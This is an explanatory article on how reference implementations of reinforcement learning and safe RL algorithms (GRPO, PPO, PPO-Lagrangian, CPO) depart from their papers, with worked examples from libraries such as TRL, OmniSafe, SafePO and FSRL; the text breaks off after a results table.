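# How reference implementations of AI safety algorithms differ from their papers

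## What reference implementations are and how they differ from papers

Researchers publish AI safety methods as papers, but other researchers compare those methods by running code, which does not always compute what the paper describes. The formula for Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a 2024 algorithm for training language models, includes a term that penalizes the model for moving away from an earlier copy of itself. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation gives that penalty a default weight of 0.04 in version 0.14.0 of the software library TRL, and zero in the mid-2026 edition. Anyone who now runs the trainer with its default settings gets GRPO without the penalty.

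A reference implementation is the code that others treat as the standard version of an algorithm. It may be the paper authors' own code or come from a library. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) report that a library version replaced the original code as the reference for the Deep Q-Network (DQN), an algorithm that learns to play Atari games. The original code had installation problems, and its authors vouched for the version in Google's library Dopamine as an accurate alternative. A re-implementation is a version that other people write from scratch, or that appears in another library. It becomes a reference implementation too if enough researchers build on it.

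Drift is any difference between the method a paper describes and what its reference implementation computes, whether it was there at release or came later. Drift is sometimes documented. For example, Hugging Face states on the trainer's page that the default leaves out the penalty, and cites several studies that found the penalty inessential. But researchers usually refer to an algorithm by name and cite its paper, without mentioning the difference. Hundal and colleagues found 23 papers, from 2017 to 2024, whose authors treated different implementations of one algorithm as interchangeable.

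### Policies, constraints and preferences

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment. At each step it observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$ and receives a reward, and training aims to make the total reward large. The agent chooses actions using a policy, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, which is usually a neural network with parameters $\theta$. A policy gradient method runs the current policy for a while, estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than the policy's average in the same state, and adjusts $\theta$ to make the better actions more probable. This difference is called the advantage, $A(s,a)$. To estimate it, most methods train a second network, the value function, which predicts future reward from a state.

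These estimates hold only near the policy that gathered the data, so one large step can ruin a policy. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) puts an explicit limit $\delta$ on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, between the old policy $\pi$ and the new one $\pi_\theta$:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\rho\, A(s,a)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big) \le \delta \;\text{ for all } s, \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

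Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) drops the explicit limit and clips the ratio $\rho$ inside the objective:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\min\big(\rho\, A(s,a),\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A(s,a)\big)\right]$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and a good action had probability 0.10 under the old policy, the objective rewards raising that probability to 0.12 but gives no additional reward for going higher. Even the TRPO formula is an idealization. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains that programs replace the limit in every state with an approximate limit on the average over the states the agent visited.

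Safe reinforcement learning adds a cost, which counts unsafe events separately from reward. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the constrained decision problem as the field's standard formalism:

$$\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $c_t$ is the cost and $d$ is the cost limit. In the experiments, $c_t$ is 1 whenever something unsafe happens, an episode lasts 1,000 steps and $d$ is 25, so a policy may average up to 25 unsafe steps per episode. The constraint applies only to the average, so a policy with no unsafe steps in nine episodes and 250 in the tenth satisfies it.

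The usual way to solve this problem is to turn the constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight, the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. Writing $J_r$ for expected total reward and $J_c$ for expected total cost, the Lagrangian objective is

$$\max_\theta \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J_r(\theta) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\theta) - d\big)$$

Training alternates between improving the policy and adjusting $\lambda$, the weight on cost. *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for the safe reinforcement learning library OmniSafe, gives the adjustment as $\lambda \leftarrow \max(\lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d),\, 0)$, where $\eta$ is a learning rate. The weight rises while the policy's cost $J_c$ exceeds the limit $d$ and falls otherwise. Adding this multiplier to PPO gives PPO-Lagrangian. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a 2017 extension of TRPO with a theoretical guarantee on cost, instead calculates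 its penalty from scratch at each update.

Training a language model from human preferences uses the same machinery on text. The language model is the policy, and its actions are the tokens, or word pieces, that it writes. Developers show people pairs of responses to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. They train a reward model to predict these judgments, and then use reinforcement learning to raise the reward model's score for the language model's responses. A KL penalty holds the model near a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before this stage, so that it does not wander into odd text that happens to score well:

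$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. Both PPO and GRPO can optimize this objective. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score from the response's score, then dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

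### From the equations to a later release

PPO-Lagrangian shows how much the code people run can differ from the equations. The equations don't specify the initial value of $\lambda$, the size of the networks, how to scale rewards, or when to stop an update, so whoever writes the first implementation has to decide. Some of the implementer's choices also change what the equations do specify.

Engstrom and colleagues compared the PPO paper with OpenAI's code and found nine changes that the paper barely mentions or omits, which they called code-level optimizations. The code scales and clips rewards, normalizes and clips observations, limits the size of gradients, sometimes lowers the learning rate over time, and uses a particular network initialization and activation function. It also trains the value function differently. The paper minimizes the squared error $(V_\theta - V_{\mathrm{targ}})^2$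 between prediction and target, whereas the code minimizes the larger of that error and a second one, calculated with the new prediction clipped to within $\varepsilon$ of the old. Engstrom and colleagues distinguish these nine changes from choices such as using PyTorch instead of TensorFlow, because the changes deliberately alter the training algorithm.

Reward scaling is riskier in a constrained problem than in ordinary reinforcement learning, where it looks harmless. If a program divides rewards by ten and leaves costs alone, any given multiplier $\lambda$ weighs cost ten times as heavily against reward. The multiplier can adapt, but the agent behaves differently in the meantime.

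Ray and colleagues based the PPO in PPO-Lagrangian on Spinning Up, an OpenAI teaching library, rather than on the OpenAI code that Engstrom's group examined. Spinning Up's PPO stops an update early instead of using other common restraints on the policy, so the two OpenAI programs called PPO restrained the policy in different ways. OpenAI released Ray and colleagues' programs as Safety Starter Agents in its *Safety Gym* announcement.

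Haste is only one reason for such gaps. *SCICOQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026), which presents a dataset of mismatches between papers and code, describes others: simplifications that make the text readable, different people writing the paper and the code, and late code changes that never get into the paper. *Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) includes page limits among the causes.

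A library's developers then write the algorithm again, in a common style that suits many algorithms at once. The page SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, from another safe reinforcement learning library, shows an advantage that combines reward and cost as

$$A = \frac{A_r - \lambda A_c}{1 + \lambda}$$

Neither the objective that Ray and colleagues print nor the one in OmniSafe's documentation includes the division by $1+\lambda$. The division doesn't change which policy is best for a given $\lambda$, and it keeps the training signal from growing as $\lambda$ grows. How much this affects a training run depends on how sensitive the rest of the program is to the size of that signal.

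SafePO also adjusts $\lambda$ with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients. SafePO's example starts $\lambda$ at 0.001, with a learning rate of 0.035, a cost limit of 25 and a measured cost of 50. The textbook rule would raise $\lambda$ to 0.876 in one step. Adam raises it to only 0.036, because its first step is about as large as the learning rate regardless of the size of the violation. In a third library, FSRL, the PPOLagrangian class uses a PID controller, a rule from control engineering that responds to the current violation, its accumulated past and its rate of change. All of these implementations appear under roughly the same name in results tables.

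Libraries keep changing after their first release. Besides setting the KL penalty to zero, TRL's developers changed how the GRPO trainer averages its loss. For two responses to one prompt, one of 10 tokens and one of 90, the original formula averages within each response first, so each response carries half the weight. The newer default averages over all tokens, so the longer response carries 90 percent. Hugging Face explains on the same page that later work had shown the original formula introduces a bias related to response length. verl's developers made the same change to the averaging in their GRPO example scripts. Both groups may well have improved the algorithm, but someone who reruns a 2025 script on a 2026 installation without setting these options to their old values trains a different model.

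A component can also vanish altogether. The first paper to train language models from human preferences did not fix $\beta$. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, part of an online course on the subject, its authors picked a target for the KL divergence and adjusted $\beta$ after each step:

$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + K e_t)$$

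If the divergence is 50 percent above target and $K$ is 0.1, the clip limits the error to 0.2 and $\beta$ grows by 2 percent. The paper's 2019 code contains this controller. TRL had its own version in release 0.11.4, but its developers deleted it in a later rewrite. Open-instruct, another training codebase, now uses a constant $\beta$ of 0.05.

### Types of drift

Baumgärtner and Gurevych sort mismatches between a paper and its code into three types. The examples below are invented.

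- Difference: the code does something other than what the paper describes. A paper limits the total cost of an episode, but the program multiplies each cost by 0.99 for every step that has passed. An unsafe event at step 500 then counts for less than a hundredth of one at the start, and the agent can be reckless late in the episode.
- Paper omission: the code contains something important that the paper leaves out. A program ends every episode at the first collision, and the paper never mentions it. No policy can then collide more than once per episode, so costs look low whatever the algorithm does.
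- Code omission: the paper describes a step that the code lacks. A paper presents a filter that blocks dangerous actions, while the public repository holds only the training loop. Anyone who downloads it measures a weaker method than the one in the paper.

Hicsonmez and colleagues report from experience in computer vision that authors sometimes raise a benchmark score by combining several models, then leave that step out of the public code. A re-implementer can also omit a component openly. Ray and colleagues, for example, reported that they ran CPO without the learned failure predictor that the original paper used to shape costs.

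Changed defaults need a separate category. Baumgärtner and Gurevych do not count a default that departs from the paper as a discrepancy if a user can restore the paper's value through a configuration file or a command. That rule is sensible for judging whether authors described their work faithfully, but it would exclude GRPO's missing penalty because a user can switch the penalty back on. Defaults matter a great deal in comparisons between methods because many people never change them. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* separately lists settings for particular papers. For GRPO, the list restores the original averaging and sets $\beta$ to 0.001, a value from the later DeepSeek-R1 paper.

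The environment can change while the algorithm's code stays the same. An audit that compares a paper with one repository will miss this when the simulator is a separate package. Safety Gym, the suite of simulated robot tasks that Ray and colleagues introduced, can report the cost of a step either as the sum of all unsafe contacts or as 1 if any occurred. A robot that touches two hazards in one step gets a cost of 2 under the first setting and 1 under the second, so the same cost limit of 25 is a different safety requirement under each. Code between the environment and the agent has similar effects. Hundal and colleagues found that Stable Baselines3, a popular library, fills gaps in the agent's view of an Atari game by repeating frames, whereas Dopamine inserts blank ones.

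### Bugs, tuning and chance

A bug is code that doesn't do what its programmer intended, whereas drift is a mismatch between the code and the paper. For example, a crash on long episodes is only a bug, and a deliberate limit on rewards that is missing from the paper is only drift. Baumgärtner and Gurevych exclude bugs from their dataset for this reason. *Do Papers Tell the Whole Story?* (2026), an audit of bioinformatics software, likewise concerns whether readers can match descriptions to code, not whether the code is correct.

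Some cases are hard to classify. In one that Baumgärtner and Gurevych reproduce, a paper describes a network layer that multiplies its input by one learned number and adds another. The code first squeezes both numbers into the range from 0 to 1, so the layer can never amplify its input or shift it downwards. This could be a mistake or an undocumented trick, and we can't tell which from the repository alone. Either way, it counts as drift when comparing methods, because if the published results came from this code, they are results for the restricted layer and not the one the paper describes.

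Tuning means choosing values for quantities that the method leaves open, such as a learning rate. Ray and colleagues tuned each class of algorithm by hand and warned readers not to take the results as the best each could do. Two groups that tune differently still run the same algorithm. Changing the penalty weight $\beta$ from 0.04 to 0.02 is tuning, but it makes more sense to call setting it to zero drift, because that removes a term from the objective. Both changes edit one number in a settings file, but when $\beta$ is zero, TRL does not even load the reference model.

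Results vary by chance with the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. Ray and colleagues ran three seeds per environment, so few that a gap between two implementations may be due to chance. Running more seeds will shrink a gap due to chance but not one caused by drift.

To save time, many developers generate a language model's responses with one program and compute the training updates with another. In theory the two programs assign identical probabilities to every token, but rounding and hardware-specific shortcuts make them differ slightly. According to Hugging Face, this mismatch biases the updates and can destabilize training. Running more seeds would not average the bias away. Hugging Face's TRL library therefore applies a correction by default when the fast generator vLLM produces the responses, and this correction is itself an addition to the GRPO formula. TRL's documentation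 is inconsistent about the default, which is described as capping the weight of badly mismatched samples in the explanatory text but as discarding them in the list of settings.

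## Safety guarantees in constrained reinforcement learning and what the code computes

Some safe reinforcement learning algorithms come with a mathematical guarantee. For Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) proved an upper bound on a policy's cost after each update. A bound that holds during training matters for an agent that learns in the real world, because a robot can injure someone before it has finished learning. At ordinary settings, however, the bound is too loose to rule out any level of cost, and implementations of CPO solve a simpler problem than the one in the theorem.

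### The bound

The theorem concerns discounted cost, which counts a cost $t$ steps ahead at $\gamma^t$ of its value. The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, and the expected discounted cost of a policy is $J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right]$. If the new policy $\pi_{k+1}$ solves CPO's update problem exactly, then

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}, \qquad \varepsilon = \max_s \left|\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{k+1}}\left[A_c(s,a)\right]\right|$$

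Here $d$ is the cost limit and $\delta$ is the largest average KL divergence that the update allows between the old policy $\pi_k$ and the new one. The cost advantage $A_c(s,a)$ is the old policy's advantage, calculated for cost instead of reward. The term $\varepsilon$ is the largest absolute value, across all states, of $A_c$ averaged over the new policy's actions. If $\varepsilon$ is 1, a single action from the new policy in the worst state changes expected future cost by as much as one unsafe step.

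The fraction on the right is the slack, the amount by which cost may exceed the limit. With $\delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the slack is $\sqrt{0.02} \times 0.99 / 0.0001$, or about 1,400. If the cost per step is at most 1, the discounted cost can't exceed $1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = 100$, so even a policy that is unsafe at every step satisfies the bound. Achiam and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.995$ in their experiments, which raises the slack to about 5,600 but the maximum discounted cost to only 200.

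A smaller $\varepsilon$ still leaves a large slack. Suppose the KL divergence is at most 0.01 in every state and no single action changes expected future cost by more than 1. Then $\varepsilon$ is at most about 0.14, and the slack is about 200. Reducing the slack to 10 with $\varepsilon = 1$ would require making $\delta$ about 20,000 times smaller, and the agent would hardly learn.

The looseness comes from the states. The exact change in cost between two policies is

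$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) - J_c(\pi_k) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_{k+1},\, a \sim \pi_{k+1}}\left[A_c(s,a)\right]$$

This formula requires the states that the new policy will visit, but the agent has data only from the old policy, so CPO uses the old policy's states instead. Small changes in behaviour at each step can gradually lead the agent to quite different states. The theorem has to allow for the worst such case, which introduces a second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, equal to 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

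Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that keeps the policy within the limit, provided the starting policy satisfies it. It adds a penalty for changing the policy to both the objective and the constraint. They didn't use it because, for discount factors near 1, the penalty is so large that the updates would be tiny. CPO makes larger updates, but they can exceed the limit. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), an extension that also accounts for how much cost varies between episodes, has a bound that likewise loosens as the discount factor approaches 1 unless $\delta$ shrinks too.

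### From the theorem to an algorithm

The problem in CPO's theorem is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[A(s,a)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[A_c(s,a)\right] \le d, \qquad \bar{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k) \le \delta$$

where the states come from the old policy, the actions come from the new one, and $\bar{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average KL divergence over those states. Solving this for a neural network would take too much computation, so Achiam and colleagues approximate it. Writing $x$ for the change in the network's parameters, their program solves

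$$\max_x \; g^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + b^\top x \le 0, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\,x^\top H x \le \delta$$

Here $g$ and $b$ are the gradients of the objective and of the constrained cost, $c = J_c(\pi_k) - d$ is the current violation, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the KL divergence.

The linear terms approximate reward and cost as changing at a constant rate over the whole step. If cost curves upward, a step can satisfy the linear constraint and violate the original one. The quadratic term approximates the KL divergence accurately for very small steps, but the true KL divergence of a larger step may exceed $\delta$, which the theorem assumes can't happen.

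The solution also requires $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}b$. For a network with 10,000 parameters, $H$ has 100 million entries. The program therefore uses conjugate gradients, a method that approaches the answer by repeatedly multiplying vectors by $H$ without storing or inverting the matrix. FSRL's version stops after at most ten rounds and adds 0.1 to the diagonal of $H$ for stability. OmniSafe's version can estimate $H$ from a fraction of the observations. With these shortcuts, the program solves even the simplified problem only approximately.

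Sampling error is probably more serious for safety. The theorem uses the true cost of the old policy, whereas the program averages the cost of the episodes it has just run and estimates $A_c$ with a second network. If an update uses 20 episodes and their costs have a standard deviation of 40, the standard error of the average is about 9, so a policy with a true cost of 34 could appear to meet a limit of 25. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* acknowledges that neither its own bound nor CPO's includes this error.

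A line search then corrects errors from the linear and quadratic approximations. The program tries the proposed step, checks the original constraints on its sample, and shortens the step until they hold. The shortened step may no longer be the best one available. The search can't detect sampling error, because it checks the step against the same data that produced it.

Sometimes no step within the KL limit would bring cost back under $d$. CPO then ignores reward and moves in the direction that lowers cost fastest:

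$$x = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^\top H^{-1} b}}\; H^{-1} b$$

This is a sensible recovery step, but the theorem assumes that the update problem has a solution. The bound therefore doesn't apply to the updates where the agent has violated its limit most badly.

Achiam and colleagues knew about these errors and added a safety margin. They trained a network to predict whether the agent would soon enter an unsafe state, and added the predicted probability to the cost, so the agent had to keep this higher total under the limit. In their experiments, this addition made up for almost all of the approximation error, although CPO nearly satisfied its constraints without it. OmniSafe's tutorial page *Constrained Policy Optimization* describes the margin as part of the algorithm, but the library's CPO source file omits it, as did the earlier version by Ray and colleagues.

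### CPO in two libraries

The library versions also differ from the paper in ways that aren't needed to approximate its method. OmniSafe's CPO measures the violation $c$ as the average total cost of an episode minus the limit, but it calculates the cost gradient $b$ from the average cost advantage per step and omits the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ that appears in the paper's constraint. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this makes $b$ 100 times smaller than the paper's formula would.

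Suppose the largest permitted step could change discounted cost by 10. Without the factor, OmniSafe calculates the possible change as 0.1 and compares that with the gap between average episode cost and the limit. If the limit is 25 and the agent averages 20, the program calculates that no permitted step could reach the limit, so it takes an ordinary TRPO step to increase reward. If the agent averages 30, the program calculates that no permitted step could bring cost back down to the limit, so it takes a step that only lowers cost. CPO's distinctive update, which raises reward while holding cost at the limit, would occur only when average cost was between 24.9 and 25.1. The exact range depends on the scale of the cost advantages, which the program never converts into episode cost.

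Within that range, there seems to be a sign error. The solution of the simplified problem has the form $x = H^{-1}(g - \nu b)/\kappa$, where $\kappa$ and $\nu$ are multipliers for the KL limit and the cost limit. For the step to land exactly on the cost limit, $\nu$ must be

$$\nu = \frac{\kappa c + g^\top H^{-1} b}{b^\top H^{-1} b}$$

OmniSafe's code subtracts the second term in the numerator instead of adding it. The formula in the CPO paper's appendix also has a minus sign, but it is for a minimization problem, where $g$ points towards lower reward. In OmniSafe's code $g$ points towards higher reward, so the sign should be plus.

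A case with two parameters shows the effect. Let $H$ be the identity matrix, $g = (1, 1)$, $b = (1, 0)$, $c = -0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$. The first parameter raises both reward and cost, the second raises only reward, and the policy can add 0.05 of cost before it reaches the limit. The best step is $(0.05, 0.132)$, which adds all of the permitted cost and gets the rest of its reward from the second parameter. OmniSafe's formula sets $\nu$ to zero and gives $(0.1, 0.1)$, which raises cost by twice the permitted amount. A line search that shortens the step by 20 percent at a time would stop at about $(0.041, 0.041)$, which is safe but gains less than half as much reward as the best step. Benchmarks of this program would therefore make CPO look more conservative than it is.

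The sign error is probably both a bug and drift, since the programmers presumably meant to follow the paper. The missing factor partly hides the error, because it makes the faulty formula run only when cost is very close to the limit.

FSRL's CPO has the signs right but discards the step length that the CPO paper derives from the KL limit. It rescales every proposed step to a length of 1 in parameter space, then tries up to ten steps, each 20 percent shorter than the last, down to a length of 0.134. If all ten fail the checks on KL divergence, cost and reward, FSRL leaves the policy at the last step it tried. OmniSafe restores the old policy instead.

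FSRL also standardizes the cost advantages by default to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then adds the change in cost predicted from them to the average episode cost, so the sum has no consistent unit. Changing the cost limit during training has no effect on the CPO update, because the method for changing it stores the new value as `cost_limit`, while the update reads `_cost_limit`. A user who lowered the limit from 25 to 10 halfway through a run would still be training against 25.

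Some departures are probably harmless. One is FSRL's default of 0.95 for the parameter that sets how far ahead advantage estimates rely on observed costs instead of the value network's predictions. Achiam and colleagues needed a value below 1 for the more complex robots, because a value of 1 exaggerated the cost gradient and led to unsafe steps. They chose 0.5 but found that 0.92, which is close to FSRL's default, worked nearly as well.

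### Discounted cost and episode cost

CPO's theorem limits discounted cost, while Safety Gym's limit of 25 applies to the plain total over an episode. These are very different numbers. If an agent has 25 unsafe steps spread evenly over 1,000, its cost per step is 0.025 and its discounted cost at $\gamma = 0.99$ is

$$0.025 \times \frac{1 - 0.99^{1000}}{1 - 0.99} \approx 2.5$$

A program that compares a discounted estimate with a limit of 25 therefore uses a limit ten times too loose, and it would accept an agent that is unsafe on 250 steps of every episode.

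Discounted cost also depends on when the unsafe steps occur. An agent that is safe for 500 steps and then unsafe for the remaining 500 has a discounted cost of only about 0.65, measured from the start of the episode, which would satisfy even the corrected limit of 2.5. So even a tight theorem about discounted cost doesn't bound the number that benchmarks report.

Liu, Cen and colleagues (2022), in the code release for *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, handle the conversion explicitly. Their algorithm, CVPO, learns from stored experience and relies on a network that predicts discounted future cost. FSRL, which contains the newer version of their code, converts an episode limit $d$ into a threshold for this network:

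$$d_{\text{threshold}} = \frac{d}{T} \cdot \frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

where $T$ is the number of steps in an episode. For $d = 25$, $T = 1000$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the threshold is 2.5. At $\gamma = 0.995$ it is about 5, so changing the discount factor without recalculating the threshold would change the safety requirement by a factor of two.

The formula treats cost as spread evenly over the episode. CVPO relies on this assumption less than an estimate from the first state would, because it averages the network's predictions over states from all parts of past episodes. But the formula still requires the correct episode length. If episodes ended after 200 steps, it would give about 10.8, and a program still set to 1,000 steps would be about four times too strict. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the length fixed, and they modified their environments so that episodes end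 only at the step limit.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced SafePO, defines the constraint using discounted cost over an infinite future, but SafePO's code updates the multiplier using the total cost of the current episodes, with 25 as the example limit. The code is arguably better than the definition, since a total of 25 unsafe steps is easy to interpret and matches what people measure. However, the policy still learns from cost advantages with a discount factor of 0.99, so the training signal for a given action mostly reflects the next hundred steps or so, while the multiplier counts unsafe steps equally at any point in the episode.

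### Dividing by $1+\lambda$

Like SafePO, OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian divides the combined advantage by $1+\lambda$. In the source file, the comment on the advantage function includes this division, but the comment on the update function gives the loss without it. Whether the division matters depends on the underlying algorithm.

In TRPO-Lagrangian it makes no difference. TRPO's step before the line search is

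$$x = \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^\top H^{-1} g}}\; H^{-1} g$$

Dividing every advantage by $1+\lambda$ divides $g$ by the same number. The vector $H^{-1}g$ shrinks by a factor of $1+\lambda$ and the square root grows by the same factor, so the step stays the same. The line search checks only whether the objective improves, and rescaling the objective doesn't change that. The tiny constants that prevent division by zero make the step depend slightly on the scale, but this matters only when the gradient is almost zero.

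PPO has no such formula for its step length. Its clipping depends on the probability ratio and the sign of the advantage, so dividing the advantages by $1+\lambda$ divides the gradient by the same factor. If $\lambda$ is 9, the gradient becomes ten times smaller, and the step shrinks equally under plain gradient ascent.

Most PPO programs use Adam, which divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. A constant factor cancels out, as it does in TRPO. But $\lambda$ changes during training, and Adam's two averages adjust at different speeds. With Adam's usual settings, the first covers roughly the last 10 gradients and the second roughly the last 1,000. Suppose $\lambda$ jumps from 0 to 9 and, without division by $1+\lambda$, the gradient becomes ten times larger. Because the second average lags behind the first, the policy's steps grow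 to about five times their normal size within 20 updates. Dividing by $1+\lambda$ removes this cause of the jump by keeping the sum of the weights on reward and cost at 1.

The division therefore mainly protects PPO when the multiplier moves fast. It also changes the weight of other terms in the objective, such as the entropy bonus that many PPO programs add to keep the agent exploring. At $\lambda = 9$, a fixed bonus counts ten times as much relative to the advantages as it would without the division. The division also shrinks gradients, so gradient clipping takes effect less often and the constant in Adam's denominator, which differs between frameworks, has more influence. The division may well be an improvement, but a PPO-Lagrangian implementation written from the equations alone will behave differently when cost is high.

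### How the multiplier moves

*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) stresses that these methods depend crucially on the value of $\lambda$. Achiam and colleagues updated $\lambda$ with the textbook rule, plain gradient descent, in the Lagrangian method they compared with CPO, whereas SafePO uses Adam. OmniSafe lets the user choose any PyTorch optimizer by name, but the comment above the update gives the textbook rule, which is accurate only if the user chooses plain gradient descent. FSRL's PID controller computes $\lambda$ by adding 0.05 times the current violation, 0.1 times its latest increase and 0.0005 times the accumulated violation.

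The table compares the first update of each rule for a cost limit of 25. The first two rules start from 0.001 with a learning rate of 0.035, as in SafePO's example. The controller starts from zero with FSRL's default settings.

| Rule | $\lambda$ after an episode cost of 50 | $\lambda$ after an episode cost of 275 |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook gradient step | 0.876 | 8.751 |
| Adam (SafePO) | 0.036 | 0.036 |
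| PID controller (FSRL) | 3.763 | 37.625 |

After the same modest violation, FSRL's controller weighs cost about 100 times as heavily as SafePO's multiplier does. If cost stayed at 50, Adam would need 25 updates to reach the value the textbook rule reaches in one, and 108 to reach the controller's. OmniSafe's example settings for PPO-Lagrangian collect 20,000 steps between updates and 10 million in total, so 108 updates would take more than a fifth of training, during which cost would have little influence on what the agent learns.

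Adam is also slow to change the direction in which it adjusts $\lambda$. Suppose cost exceeds the limit by 25 for ten updates and then falls to 25 below it. The textbook rule lowers $\lambda$ immediately, but Adam with its usual settings keeps raising it for four more updates because its running average still includes the earlier violations.

Adam may still be the right choice, because the textbook rule can overshoot badly if the learning rate is too high. A learning rate that suits one rule may also work badly for another. Achiam and colleagues tried learning rates of 0.001 and 0.01 for their Lagrangian method and reported results for 0.01, which worked better. They also found that starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the agent within its limit but could greatly reduce reward. When a paper reports that an algorithm beat "PPO-Lagrangian", the result may depend as much on the rule for updating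 the multiplier as on the algorithm.

### What disclosure repairs

CPO's own approximations are standard and disclosed. Achiam and colleagues promised only "near-constraint satisfaction", described each approximation, and added the safety margin because of them. Ji and colleagues warn that the approximations can occasionally lead to bad updates. OmniSafe's page on a competing algorithm, *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, lists sampling error, the Taylor approximations and conjugate gradients as drawbacks of CPO.

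Disclosing these approximations lets careful readers treat the theorem as motivation for the algorithm rather than as a safety guarantee, and lets other programmers reproduce the approximations. The notes in CVPO's code release also explain what users must keep fixed for the cost limit to have its intended meaning.

But users can't tell from a list of approximations how large the combined error is. They can't learn this from the bound either, which allows more cost than is possible even before any approximations are made. The CPO paper's disclosure also doesn't cover choices that library developers made years later, such as FSRL's rescaled steps or the missing factor in OmniSafe, so users have to find those in the source code. OmniSafe's tutorial may even mislead them, because it reprints the bound and describes the safety margin that the code lacks. It also shows a line search that accepts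 steps up to 1.5 times the KL limit, while the current source accepts none above the limit.

The best evidence that CPO works despite its approximations comes from experiments. Achiam and colleagues used it to train three simulated robots on two kinds of task, in five combinations, and it kept cost close to the limit in all of them. They used their own program, written in the rllab framework, and in four of the five combinations the cost they constrained and plotted included the safety margin. These results are good evidence for that program, but a library version with different units, different step lengths and no margin needs its own tests.

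## Experiments on implementation details in general deep reinforcement learning

Researchers have measured the effects of implementation details most thoroughly in ordinary deep reinforcement learning, where an agent maximizes reward with no safety constraint. They use two kinds of experiment: ablations, which switch individual details on and off in one program, and library comparisons, which run the same algorithm with the same settings in several codebases. An ablation can show which details change a result, but only among those tested. A library comparison also picks up the effects of differences that nobody has noticed, but it doesn't separate them from the effects of bugs and configuration mistakes, so finding the cause takes further work.

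### Switching details on and off

Engstrom and colleagues found nine code-level optimizations in OpenAI's PPO program and had enough computing power to test four of them in every combination: the clipped value loss, reward scaling, the network initialization and the gradual lowering of the learning rate. They trained the 16 resulting versions of PPO at several learning rates on two simulated robots, Humanoid and Walker2d, and compared the versions using five runs of each at its best learning rate. Reward scaling, initialization and the falling learning rate each had a significant effect, and PPO reached its highest rewards only with all three. The researchers did not list the clipped value loss among the optimizations with a significant effect.

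They then asked how much of PPO's advantage over TRPO comes from such details. The usual PPO program contained the optimizations and the usual TRPO program did not, so comparing the two could not show whether the advantage came from PPO's clipped objective, as many researchers believed. Engstrom and colleagues added two programs to separate the effects. PPO-M, for "minimal", has the clipped objective and none of the optimizations, while TRPO+ is TRPO with optimizations modelled on PPO's. The table gives average rewards, each from at least 80 trained agents, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

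| Program | Optimizations | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | yes | 3,292 [3,157–3,426] | 2,513 [2,391–2,632] | 806 [785–827] |
| PPO-M | no | 2,735 [2,602–2,866] | 2,142 [2,008–2,279] | 674 [656–695] |
| TRPO | no | 2,791 [2,709–2,873] | 2,043 [1,948–2,136] | 586 [576–596] |
| TRPO+ | yes | 3,050 [2,976–3,126] | 2,466 [2,381–2,549] | 1,030 [979–1,083] |
| AAI | | 242 | 99 | 224 |
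| ACLI | | 557 | 421 | 444 |

The last two rows are summary measures, called average algorithmic improvement and average code-level improvement:

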